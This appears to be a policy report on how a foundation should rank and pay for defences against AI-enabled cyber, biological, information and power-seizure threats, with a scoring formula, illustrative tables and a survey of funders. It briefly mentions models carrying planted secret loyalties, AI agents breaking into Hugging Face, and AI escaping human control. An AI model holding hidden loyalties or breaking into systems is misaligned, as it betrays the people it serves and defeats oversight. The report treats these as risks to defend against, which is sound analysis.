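Score = (P × L × s × w × t × a) ÷ C

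- **P** is the probability that the attack happens during the period, say ten years, if nobody funds the project.
- **L** is the loss if it happens, in the same unit for every project. Deaths are a workable unit, but the funder then has to decide how many deaths would be as bad as a lasting dictatorship.
- **s** is the share of the loss that the technology averts once it is working and in place. If it prevents attacks, s is the share of attacks it stops.
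- **w** is the chance that the technology works outside the laboratory.
- **t** is the chance that people are using it before the attack comes, assuming it works.
- **a** is the share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway. If a government would have paid for the same project five years into the ten, and the risk is steady, a is 50%.
- **C** is the whole cost, including upkeep.

A funder who lowers both s and t because filters might arrive late counts the delay twice. If a technology protects against several threats, the funder should calculate the top line for each threat and add the results.

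Some of these inputs have published estimates, mostly in biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a 0.15% chance per year (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic by engineering a virus. The estimate rises to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if AI could teach another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also help plan the attack.

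Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a figure for s. The median expert in its survey put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also had to keep leading models closed and hard to trick, and DNA suppliers had to screen orders and customers. Together, the safeguards would avert (1.25 − 0.4) ÷ 1.25 = 68% of the risk. This estimate is expert opinion, and it doesn't show funders how much each safeguard contributes. The first safeguard is also hard to achieve, because open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones.

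### Four candidates, with invented numbers

Suppose the foundation works in a country of 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population. The numbers below are illustrative, with a plausible range in brackets. The pandemic's death toll is 1% of Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million worldwide. Its 15% probability over ten years combines the experts' 0.3% a year, or about 3% over the decade, with an assumed 12% for natural pandemics.

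| | Repairing hospital and power software | Air filters in classrooms | Signed emergency messages | Audits for secret loyalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wave of attacks on essential services | Severe respiratory pandemic | Forged order during a disaster | Lasting seizure of power |
| P, over ten years | 50% (30–80%) | 15% (8–25%) | 20% (5–40%) | 1% (0.1–5%) |
| L, in deaths or their equivalent | 500 (100–2,000) | 25,000 (1,000–100,000) | 200 (20–1,000) | 200,000 (20,000–2 million) |
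| s | 10% (5–20%) | 0.4% (0.1–0.7%) | 20% (5–40%) | 5% (1–20%) |
| w | 90% (80–95%) | 90% (70–95%) | 50% (20–80%) | 20% (5–50%) |
| t | 70% (50–85%) | 70% (50–90%) | 80% (60–90%) | 30% (10–60%) |
| a | 50% (20–80%) | 80% (60–95%) | 70% (40–90%) | 80% (60–95%) |
| Deaths averted | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Deaths averted per $1 million | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

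For the software repairs, the calculation is 0.5 × 500 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7.9. The signed messages avert the fewest deaths but get the highest score, because the narrow version of that project is cheap. Four fifths of the filters' score comes from natural pandemics, so a foundation that counted only attacks and laboratory accidents would score the filters at 0.15 and rank them last.

The audits' score is much less certain than the others. If each range in the table covers the middle 90% of possibilities, and the inputs are unrelated, the audits' score spans a factor of more than a thousand, compared with about forty for the repairs. Part of that uncertainty comes from a disagreement about values, which no study could settle. Someone who thinks a lasting dictatorship is as bad as 2 million deaths would score the audits at 4.8 per $1 million, far ahead of everything else.

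Multiplying central estimates is also only an approximation. Righetti's central figures, 0.15% a year and 2.5 million deaths, multiply to 3,750 deaths a year. His simulation, which draws each input from its full range thousands of times, gives about 2,000. A funder can run the same kind of simulation in a spreadsheet in an afternoon.

A project can also top the ranking without being worth funding. The repairs cost about $1.3 million per death averted, whereas the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. A foundation that can fund anything needs another reason to choose defence. It might believe that the worst cases are much worse than those in the table, for example because they could end civilisation.

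### When a study is worth more than a project

Trials have left the effect of air filters uncertain, so the share of deaths they would avert could easily be 0.1% or 0.7% instead of 0.4%. That would change their score to 0.19, the lowest of the candidates, or 1.32, the highest.

Suppose the foundation must put $10 million into either the repairs or the filters, and considers the high and low figures for the filters equally likely. Without more information, it should choose the repairs, which avert 7.9 deaths, compared with an average of 7.6 for the filters. A perfectly accurate trial would let it switch to the filters if they work well, averting 13.2 deaths, and keep the repairs if they don't. The average of 13.2 and 7.9 is about 10.6, so running the trial first would avert an average of 2.7 more deaths than choosing the repairs now. If the trial costs $500,000, it averts 5.4 deaths per $1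 million, about five times the score of the best project in the table.

A real trial would be less accurate. If it gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would be worth about 1.5 deaths averted, which still beats every project. Delay could reduce the trial's value more than inaccuracy would. If waiting for the result cut the chance of having either project in place in time from 70% to 50%, the foundation would do better to fund the repairs at once.

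The trial is valuable only because its result could change the decision. If the filters could avert at most 7 deaths, the foundation would choose the repairs regardless of the result, and the money spent on the trial would be wasted. The trial is worth most when a large budget depends on the result and nobody has committed the money yet. A government about to spend $1 billion on school ventilation should pay far more for the same evidence.

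One trial shows that even a surprising result may not change a ranking. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. The share who completed the three main tasks was 5.2% among those with AI and the internet and 6.6% among those with only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 experts and forecasters had predicted a median of 27% for the AI group.

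When 65 of the forecasters saw the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the foundation adopted the new figure, a project to screen DNA orders would lose a third of its score, but the filters' score would fall only from 0.76 to 0.71, because most of their benefit comes from natural pandemics. The trial tested models from summer 2025, so anyone using its result now would want it repeated. The forecasters said that if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would raise their median estimate to 0.7%.

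### What a few months can buy

The input a, the share that would not have happened anyway, depends on how much sooner a grant makes a technology available. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that the market will produce most valuable AI applications fairly soon after they become possible, so no grant is likely to bring one forward by decades. The gain might be a few weeks or months for products that companies are already keen to sell, and many months or even years for those with few paying customers.

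Forethought thinks even a short gain can matter, because it might mean a defence arrives before the dangerous capability it counters instead of after it. Suppose criminals will have a tool that takes over power companies' control systems in month 12, and a tool that blocks it is due in month 14. A grant that speeds up the defence by three months delivers it in month 11, so power companies are protected from the start instead of being exposed for two months. If the defence was due in month 20, the same grant shortens the exposure from eight months to five, but criminals still have their tool before the defence is ready.

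Nobody knows these dates in advance. If the defence is equally likely to arrive at any point from a year before the attack tool to a year after it, speeding it up by three months moves it from after the attack tool to before it in one case in eight (3 ÷ 24). This reversal is especially valuable when attackers would strike at once and the damage is permanent, as with a seizure of power. When attacks arrive steadily, as with phishing, having the defence three months sooner avoids about three months of losses, whichever tool arrives first.

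Forethought suggests speeding up an AI application by collecting the data a model will need, creating tests that let developers measure progress, building software around existing models and persuading AI companies to set aside computing power for the work. For loyalty audits, a public collection of models with planted loyalties would provide both training data and a test. Sometimes the obstacle has little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface or a lack of trust.

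Some of this work will be wasted. Forethought warns in its appendices that automation may make the same work trivially cheap later, or that a new generation of models may make it irrelevant. It therefore prefers good datasets to software designed for one model, and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. By that reasoning, the foundation should start the school filter trial now, because the trial needs a winter of real infections no matter how good AI becomes. The foundation could postpone writing software that a model may produce next year for a tenth of the price, unless having it a year earlier is worth the extra cost.

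### Tools that serve every domain

Forethought puts particular weight on two groups of tools that aren't specific to any one threat. The first helps people anticipate events and judge what to believe, for instance through AI forecasting and fact-checking. The second helps groups reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could explore thousands of possible deals between governments without revealing either side's secrets, and an AI inspector could check compliance with a treaty without leaking what it saw.

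A forecasting tool prevents deaths only by improving other people's decisions, so it has no obvious place in the formula. If it made $200 million of their defensive spending 5% more effective, it would be worth as much as another $10 million of that spending. It could help the power company decide when to retrain its crews and a health ministry decide when to order respirators, whereas a filter helps only against airborne disease.

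Forecasts could be much better. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the Active Site study, the virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting said 16%, which was still three times too high. These forecasters had also been years out on the troubleshooting test, so a funder can't solve the problem just by hiring them.

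Better forecasts are also useful only if someone is willing to act on them, as Britain's neglected pandemic exercise showed. Before the tool is built, a funder might therefore want a ministry to agree which decisions it will use the forecasts for.

The coordination tools are also dangerous. Forethought notes that some could help a clique take power and keep it, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. A treaty-inspection tool that also reported on the political opposition would be a surveillance system. As with any other defence, assessing these tools requires asking who controls them.

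Forethought said that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on useful AI applications, including those aimed at a single threat. The figure is a judgement with no calculation behind it. The argument for shifting some effort is stronger than the argument for 30%, because nobody has yet measured how much a forecasting or negotiation tool improves a government's decisions.

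### How experts have ranked real candidates

Two groups have published rankings using simpler methods. Both asked, in effect, how much good an idea would do and how achievable it was.

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, a paper in RAND's external publication series, collected proposals from earlier reports and arranged them by the steps someone would take to create a biological threat with AI. They then judged each proposal by its projected feasibility and impact, and chose seven strategies containing twelve measures:

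- removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, which accounts for five of the twelve measures
- filtering what people ask of specialised biological design tools, and what the tools produce
- building AI agents for biosecurity
- paying people who report safety flaws
- enforcing existing rules on materials and equipment
- improving disease surveillance and the ability to trace an attack to its source
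- checking records of how someone designed a sequence before making the DNA

Collecting proposals from many reports makes it less likely that one team's favourite idea wins by default. But the list includes only ideas that somebody has already proposed, and a list built around the making of a weapon was unlikely to include air filters. The two criteria, feasibility and effectiveness, also leave out whether the work would happen anyway. AI companies, for instance, have their own reasons to pay people who report safety flaws, so a foundation might add little there.

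The other ranking is broader. For *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. The specialists scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score was how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25.

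| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
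| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The last two areas come from a separate list of problems that respondents considered important but hard to solve. Detecting modified models is the closest match to the foundation's loyalty audits. Its low tractability score is for a project with $10 million and two years, so a government with ten times the money might reasonably rank it higher. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for several of the security problems on that list.

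The order at the top is fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and if one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to third. Only about a tenth of the 515 people invited took part. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and asked participants to rate areas they knew, so some were probably rating their own subject. Two areas in the published top fifteen fall below the stated minimum of 4 for tractability, and one of them is also on the list of hard problems.

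More seriously, multiplying marks can understate the differences between projects. Someone could strongly agree that an idea would reduce severe harm, and so give it a 5, whether it averted 200 deaths or 200 million. The best possible promise score is only 25 times the worst, while the real benefits of two projects might differ by a factor of thousands. The survey is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist, which the funder can then examine with the fuller formula.

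RAND's August report on biological threats does not rank its nine measures, which its lead author described to Axios as a "layered system". Leaving them unranked makes sense for a government that can pursue all nine, but a foundation that can afford only one has to choose.

The fuller formula also leaves out harm that the project itself might cause. If the software that finds flaws for the hospital repairs leaked and raised the chance of a wave of attacks from 50% to 51%, the leak would cause five expected deaths and cancel most of the 7.9 averted. The funder has to subtract such harms separately, including the risk of dictatorship that comes with mass surveillance. The formula also treats 500 deaths in poor districts with old hospitals the same as 500 spread across the country, which a funder may not want to do.

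### From a list to a portfolio

The scores in the worked example are averages over the whole grant, but the first dollars usually do the most good. For example, engineers would repair the most exposed hospitals first, and schools would start by putting filters in the most crowded classrooms. The next table splits each project into $2 million steps, again with illustrative numbers.

| Deaths averted by each successive $2 million | Software repairs | Air filters | Signed messages | Loyalty audits |
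|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Second | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

With $10 million, the foundation should fund the five steps with the largest numbers: two of repairs, two of filters and one of signed messages. Together they avert 10.2 deaths, compared with 7.9 if all the money goes to repairs. The first step of audits ranks just below these five. If that step paid for a blind test of whether auditors can find planted loyalties, the information might be worth more than the 1.6 deaths, which would be a good reason to include it.

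Splitting the money is a mistake when a project achieves little below a certain size, as with the campaign to get more DNA suppliers to screen orders. Half the funding could bring much less than half the benefit, so the foundation should either fund the campaign properly or leave it to someone else. Other funders' spending also affects how much a grant achieves. If a government has just paid for the first $4 million of hospital repairs, the foundation's first step there averts 1.5 deaths instead of 2.4.

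When several projects defend against the same attack, the best portfolio depends on whether they could fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for keeping AI systems safe with seven ways they might fail, to see how far the failures overlap. A funder can use the same method by making a table of projects and causes of failure. The foundation's table would show that software repairs and loyalty audits could both stall if an AI company withdrew access to its models, and that a long blackout would stop the filters and keep signed messages from reaching phones.

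Because these four projects address different harms, such overlaps don't reduce the average number of deaths averted, provided each project's w and t already account for them. But the overlaps do make very good and very bad outcomes more likely. A funder who cares only about the average can ignore this, but one who wants to prevent several simultaneous failures from causing society to collapse should pay something to avoid it.

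Attackers who choose their targets complicate the ranking more, because the probability of one attack then depends on the defences against another. Suppose a group can attack either a hospital network, where success would cause 100 deaths, or a water system, where it would cause 80. Each attack has a 50% chance of success, so the group picks the hospital network, for an expected 50 deaths. If the foundation halves the chance of success there, the simple formula gives a saving of 25 lives. But the group switches to the water system and causes an expected 40 deaths, so the defence saves only 10 lives.

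A police unit that stopped 30% of plots against any target would save 15, even though a 30% cut looks less impressive than halving the risk at the hospital. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses this kind of choice. It starts with sites that the defender must guard separately, then adds measures such as intelligence and border defence. If attackers switch easily between targets, the funder should favour measures that cover many targets, or strengthen the weak targets together.

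### Does one undefended domain defeat the strategy?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that any such portfolio would be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development. If powerful AI eventually reaches terrorists, some of whom don't fear retaliation, society has to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction the AI could help them build. Barnett and Scher consider that a very demanding requirement, and think biological weapons in particular may remain much easier to make than to defend against.

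Whether the objection succeeds depends first on how large the risk is without defences. Suppose each of the four threats has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the total risk is 18.5%. Adding the four risks gives 20%, which is close because the individual risks are small.

| Risk in the undefended domain | Total risk before | Total risk after halving the other three |
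|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 90% | 91.4% | 90.7% |

Defending only three domains removes about a third of the total risk in the first case but almost none in the second, because there catastrophe is likely to come from the fourth domain anyway. People who agree with Barnett and Scher tend to think the world is closer to the second case, which gives them good reason to spend their money on the fourth domain or on slowing AI down. The experts' estimates of 0.3–1.5% a year for a major human-caused epidemic are closer to the first case, but they don't cover extinction or AI systems that escape human control, the danger that worries Barnett and Scher most.

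Attackers who switch domains can cancel the gain from defence even when all the risks are small. Halving three risks of 5% lowers the total risk of catastrophe by about 7.5 percentage points. If 40% of the thwarted attackers turned to the undefended domain and succeeded there, the gain would shrink to 4.5 points, and if all of them did, it would vanish. If a biological attack killed ten times as many people as a cyberattack, a cyber defence would lead to more deaths than no defence if more than one in ten of the attacks it stopped were replaced by biological ones.

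That much switching between domains seems unlikely. A ransomware gang wants money and a general planning a coup wants to rule the country, so neither has reason to start a pandemic. Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents involve no attacker who could switch. Most switching happens within a domain, as it does with ransomware gangs. The exception is someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, and AI could help them move from one weapon to another by supplying the skills they lack. Foundations should therefore weigh the risk of switching most carefully for projects aimed at terrorists, and hardly need to consider it for projects against accidents or fraud.

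Barnett and Scher's argument is stronger over longer periods. A steady 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century. Halving the annual risk still leaves a 39% chance, so partial defence postpones the problem more than it solves it. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive technology may avoid some risks, and suggest that strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials would make it more workable. They prefer a halt, but describe it as difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". Even if governments agreed to a halt, they would still need the filters and the repaired hospital software while it lasted, because it would not stop natural pandemics or remove the AI models that criminals had already downloaded.

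## Paying for defences

The foundation's best $10 million portfolio combined software repairs, air filters and signed messages, but no single kind of payment suits all of them. A prize is little use to a volunteer maintainer who cannot afford months of unpaid work to compete for it, and a research grant does not give a vaccine maker any customers. A funder should find out why nobody has already built a defence before choosing how to pay for it.

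### Matching the payment to the obstacle

| Obstacle | Instrument | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether the idea works | Research grant | Testing whether auditors can find planted loyalties | The funder pays even if the work fails |
| The goal is easy to measure, but nobody knows who can reach it | Prize | DARPA's contest for automatic software repair | Contestants need their own money, and may aim at the test |
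| A new product would have no sure buyer | Advance purchase commitment | A vaccine for a disease that may never come | The buyer has to define success years ahead |
| The product exists, but the public needs more than people will buy | Government procurement | Respirators for essential workers | Slow, and easier for large suppliers |
| Companies would bear the cost while others got the benefit | Regulation | Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Slow, and stops at the border |
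| Customers will pay, but the company needs money to start | Venture capital | Security software for hospitals | Steers the company towards its richest customers |
| Everyone uses it and nobody pays for its upkeep | Maintenance funding | Free software libraries, stored masks | Easy to cut, because nothing visible happens at first |

A prize can take a long time to produce a winner. In 2014 the British innovation charity Nesta launched an £8 million prize for a quick test to show whether an infection needs antibiotics, and which ones. A test for urinary infections won ten years later.

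Regulation can create demand without the government buying anything. The new American DNA rules, for example, give suppliers a reason to adopt verified screening software. Suppliers and their customers bear the cost, which is a good reason to make a defence compulsory only after somebody has shown it works.

Entrepreneur First's defensive programme shows what venture capital can fund. According to 80,000 Hours, the programme's 2024 terms offered twelve weeks of living expenses, then twelve weeks of help raising money from other investors. The incubator also had the option to invest $250,000, which might pay for two engineers to write the first version of a security product but would not get a vaccine into a clinical trial.

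Maintenance is cheap by comparison but still hard to fund. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to improve the security of open-source software. At $150,000 each, that would pay about 80 engineers for one year, but the software will need maintenance every year.

### How large a purchase commitment has to be

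Suppose a company thinks it can develop a nasal spray that protects against many respiratory viruses. Development would cost $100 million and has a 30% chance of success. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about its average result, will try if its expected profit from sales exceeds the cost of development:

0.3 × profit > $100 million, so profit > $100 million ÷ 0.3 ≈ $333 million

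Profit here means revenue minus the cost of making the spray, before subtracting development costs. If each dose sells for $15 and costs $5 to make, the buyer must promise to buy more than 33.3 million doses. A promise to buy 40 million would commit the buyer to $600 million, but the buyer pays only if the spray works, so the average payment is $180 million.

A real company would probably want more. If it spends the $100 million now, earns the profit in five years and has investors who expect 10% a year, the threshold rises to about $537 million. Competition also raises the threshold. Even without the 10% return, if two companies try independently and split the sales when both succeed, each needs a total market worth about $392 million in profit. But the buyer's chance of getting at least one working spray rises from 30% to 51%.

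The buyer could instead give one company a $100 million grant. In this simple model, the average cost of getting the company to try is the same, since a 30% chance of paying $333 million in profit also averages $100 million. But with a grant, the buyer bears the loss if the company fails, and the company may know its odds better than the buyer does. A company that privately puts its chances at 5% would take the grant but ignore the purchase commitment, which would be worth only about $17 million to it on average.

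However, a small company may be unable to wait until delivery to be paid. In 2004 the American government ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from a company called VaxGen for $877.5 million, with almost nothing due before delivery. VaxGen missed a deadline to start a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. Congress then let officials pay companies for progress before delivery. In 2020 Pfizer, which could finance its own work, agreed to supply 100 million doses of its Covid vaccine for $1.95 billion, to be paid only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it.

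A buyer can combine the two methods. If a grant covers $60 million of the spray's development, the company risks only $40 million and needs a prospective profit of about $133 million.

#### Defining success

The contract has to define success before anyone knows what the product will look like. For the spray, it might require approval by a regulator, a shelf life of three years at room temperature, and an independent trial in which users catch at least 50% fewer respiratory infections. It should also name the virus families the product must work against. It should not require the product to be a nasal spray, because that would exclude a better product such as a yearly injection. An independent panel, appointed at the start, should judge whether a product qualifies.

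The company also has to trust the buyer. Once the company has spent $100 million on development, the buyer could offer $6 a dose instead of $15, and the company would still do better by accepting than by selling nothing. A legally binding contract, or money held by a third party, guards against this.

#### Paying for a product nobody uses

If people dislike the spray and nobody uses it, the buyer has wasted the money. The buyer can reduce this risk by paying only for doses that hospitals or countries order, and by making them pay part of the price. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation did roughly this to create a market for pneumococcal vaccines, using $1.5 billion to top up the price of doses that lower-income countries had requested.

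A spray kept for epidemics is a form of insurance, even if it is never used, so paying per dose is the wrong arrangement. It would be better to pay the company a yearly fee to keep a stock and a working production line, with surprise checks that it can deliver. Britain's health service already pays a fixed annual fee for some new antibiotics, however few patients need them.

Buyers may also want the right to cancel if something better appears. But if the company sees a 20% chance of cancellation after it succeeds, the profit it needs rises from $333 million to about $417 million.

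### Who pays now

| Source | Amount | What recipients get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million in initial grants | Cash |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience and life sciences together | $25 billion "in the years ahead" | A pledge |
| OpenAI, help for essential services | $1 billion over about six months | Subsidised products, training and support |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | More than $1 billion expected in 2026 | Cash |
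| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | More than $150 million so far in 2026 | Cash |
| Hewlett Foundation, security and new technology | $100 million over five years | Cash |
| Entrepreneur First | Option to invest $250,000 per company (2024 terms) | Investment, living expenses and advice |

#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is on paper the richest charity in the United States. Its tax filing valued its stake in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year.

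The Foundation announced its resilience programme in June 2026, when it was finalising the first grants, worth about $130 million. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for organisations that cannot afford it, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The biological plans include protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which address the gap in the Harvard team's strategy.

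The $25 billion pledge has no published timetable or split between resilience and disease research. The Foundation expected to spend more than $1 billion across several programmes in the following year. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would last 25 years, so most of it may not be available for defences planned for 2027.

By December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Much of the approved money was probably for purposes other than resilience. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) lists $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for studying the economy. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) adds more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces $50 million for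 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets. These grants come to about $525 million, so resilience may account for less than half of the $1 billion.

In a later resilience grant, the Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that sequences wastewater and nasal swabs to look for unknown pathogens.

#### OpenAI's subsidy

OpenAI, the company, makes separate commitments. In the largest, made in September, it promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security models, along with training, technical support and partnerships. It aimed for recipients to use this within six months. Priority goes to water and power companies, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

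Critical services have long lacked money, staff and time for security, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out. Daybreak could help a small water company check its code, and the training should save its staff some time. But the water company cannot use model access to hire a night-shift technician or replace an old pump controller. The subsidy may also cost OpenAI much less than its stated value. For example, if running the models costs 40 cents per dollar OpenAI charges (a hypothetical figure), $1 billion of access costs $400 million to supply.

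Other offers are smaller. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to security teams, including Trail of Bits and Calif, the firm that found a way to exploit the PHP flaw. It also gives verified government bodies half-price access to its standard defensive service, but charges them full price for the more specialised one. According to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, applying guarantees neither funding nor access, so a hospital should not budget for the credits until it receives them.

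#### Independent foundations

Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the fastest-growing funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation's commitments to AI safety, security and training new researchers rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, while its biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million to $65 million.

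Coefficient Giving has also become much quicker at approving grants. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) quotes an American funder who said five months from the call for proposals to payment was the best case. That is most of the six-and-a-half-month adaptation window for cyberattacks. Coefficient Giving now says staff time is its main constraint, and small grants take a lot of staff time relative to their size. Its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals reduced that work by asking for no more than 500 words at the first stage.

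Cybersecurity has fewer large charitable funders. The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million on it between 2014 and 2023, then closed the programme as planned. In July 2026 it announced a broader programme whose first priority is protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks.

#### Governments

Governments spend far more than any of these. In fiscal year 2024, Congress gave about $2.8 billion to the main American programmes that develop, buy and store medical defences, and about $2.9 billion to the cybersecurity agency CISA.

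Much less public money reaches outside researchers who study how AI changes attacks. The Paris Peace Forum finds that the new AI institutes in Germany and Japan test models but do not fund external research. Italy has earmarked up to €1 billion in venture capital for AI and cybersecurity companies. The European Commission plans a "Grand Challenge" on using AI to repair software flaws. Britain gives more to outside researchers. Its Alignment Project, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, has more than £27 million and funded 60 projects in its first round, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

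### Which defences lack a funder

The published sums cover different periods and purposes, so they support only a rough comparison of the four threats.

Governments spend billions on both cybersecurity and biological defence. Coefficient Giving's $150 million for biology is about 5% of the American medical programmes' budget, but it can support work that those programmes neglect, such as air cleaning. In cybersecurity, the biggest new commitment pays mostly for AI models and help with using them, but people to write, test and install fixes are scarcest.

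Information defences receive much less, and the clearest figure is for journalism. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, and calls it the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Local reporters help people find out what is true, but they do not audit chatbots or make sure that a health ministry's digital signature stays attached to a file when it is uploaded. None of the programmes above is designed for either task.

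Checks on concentrated power are less well funded. The Foundation's four areas do not mention seizures of power, and none of the other programmes publishes a budget for preventing them. Some AI safety funding will still help by supporting research on hidden objectives. It is less clear who would pay for tamper-evident logs of government orders, strong AI tools for courts, or the legal work of deciding who must approve a detention.

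Governments and AI companies, the richest funders, are also poorly placed to fill this gap. A government would be funding limits on itself, and an AI company would be paying people to investigate whether its own leaders had planted a loyalty in its models. That leaves independent foundations and legislatures. The first step of loyalty audits in the earlier portfolio would cost $2 million, about 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and security this year.

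### When AI companies pay for protection from AI

OpenAI announced its $1 billion subsidy on the day it launched Astra, The Straits Times reported. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July. The company was selling a model that could make attacks easier while subsidising a defence that runs on its own products. A water company that builds its security around Daybreak may have to pay the normal price from the seventh month or start again with another supplier.

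The Foundation's conflict of interest is also financial. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $16.7 billion, two thirds of its $25 billion pledge. Its board, which is almost identical to the company's, therefore has a reason to dislike any rule that would slow the company down, even if its grant officers are sincere. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the board, which brings in expertise, but the Foundation's money still comes from its stake in OpenAI.

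Donors can also influence which questions people ask. Zaremba told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" or electricity, so society has to be resilient to the outcomes. That comparison leaves out the companies that decide when to release more powerful models. A funder who accepts it could support hundreds of good defences and never ask whether a particular model should have been released. OpenAI could also cite the grants when lawmakers propose stricter rules, even though an early-warning system does not make a dangerous model safe.

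The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026) objects in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months disappeared with it, and the Paris Peace Forum notes that no other funder was ready to take over its grantees. A crash in AI shares could leave many more organisations without funding at once, because their funders would all lose money for the same reason.

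#### The case for taking the money

Refusing the money would not remove the danger, because other companies would still build models that help attackers, and criminals can already download some. A town with an exposed water system would be no safer if a charity turned down the funding. Fairness is another reason to accept it, since companies that increase a risk should pay towards reducing it. A voluntary grant can also arrive years before a tax.

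The conflict of interest matters most when the recipient has to judge the donor. A laboratory looking for viruses in sewage will get the same result whoever pays for the sequencing. A group that evaluates OpenAI's models with OpenAI's funding could lose that income by publishing an unfavourable result, so it needs much stronger protection.

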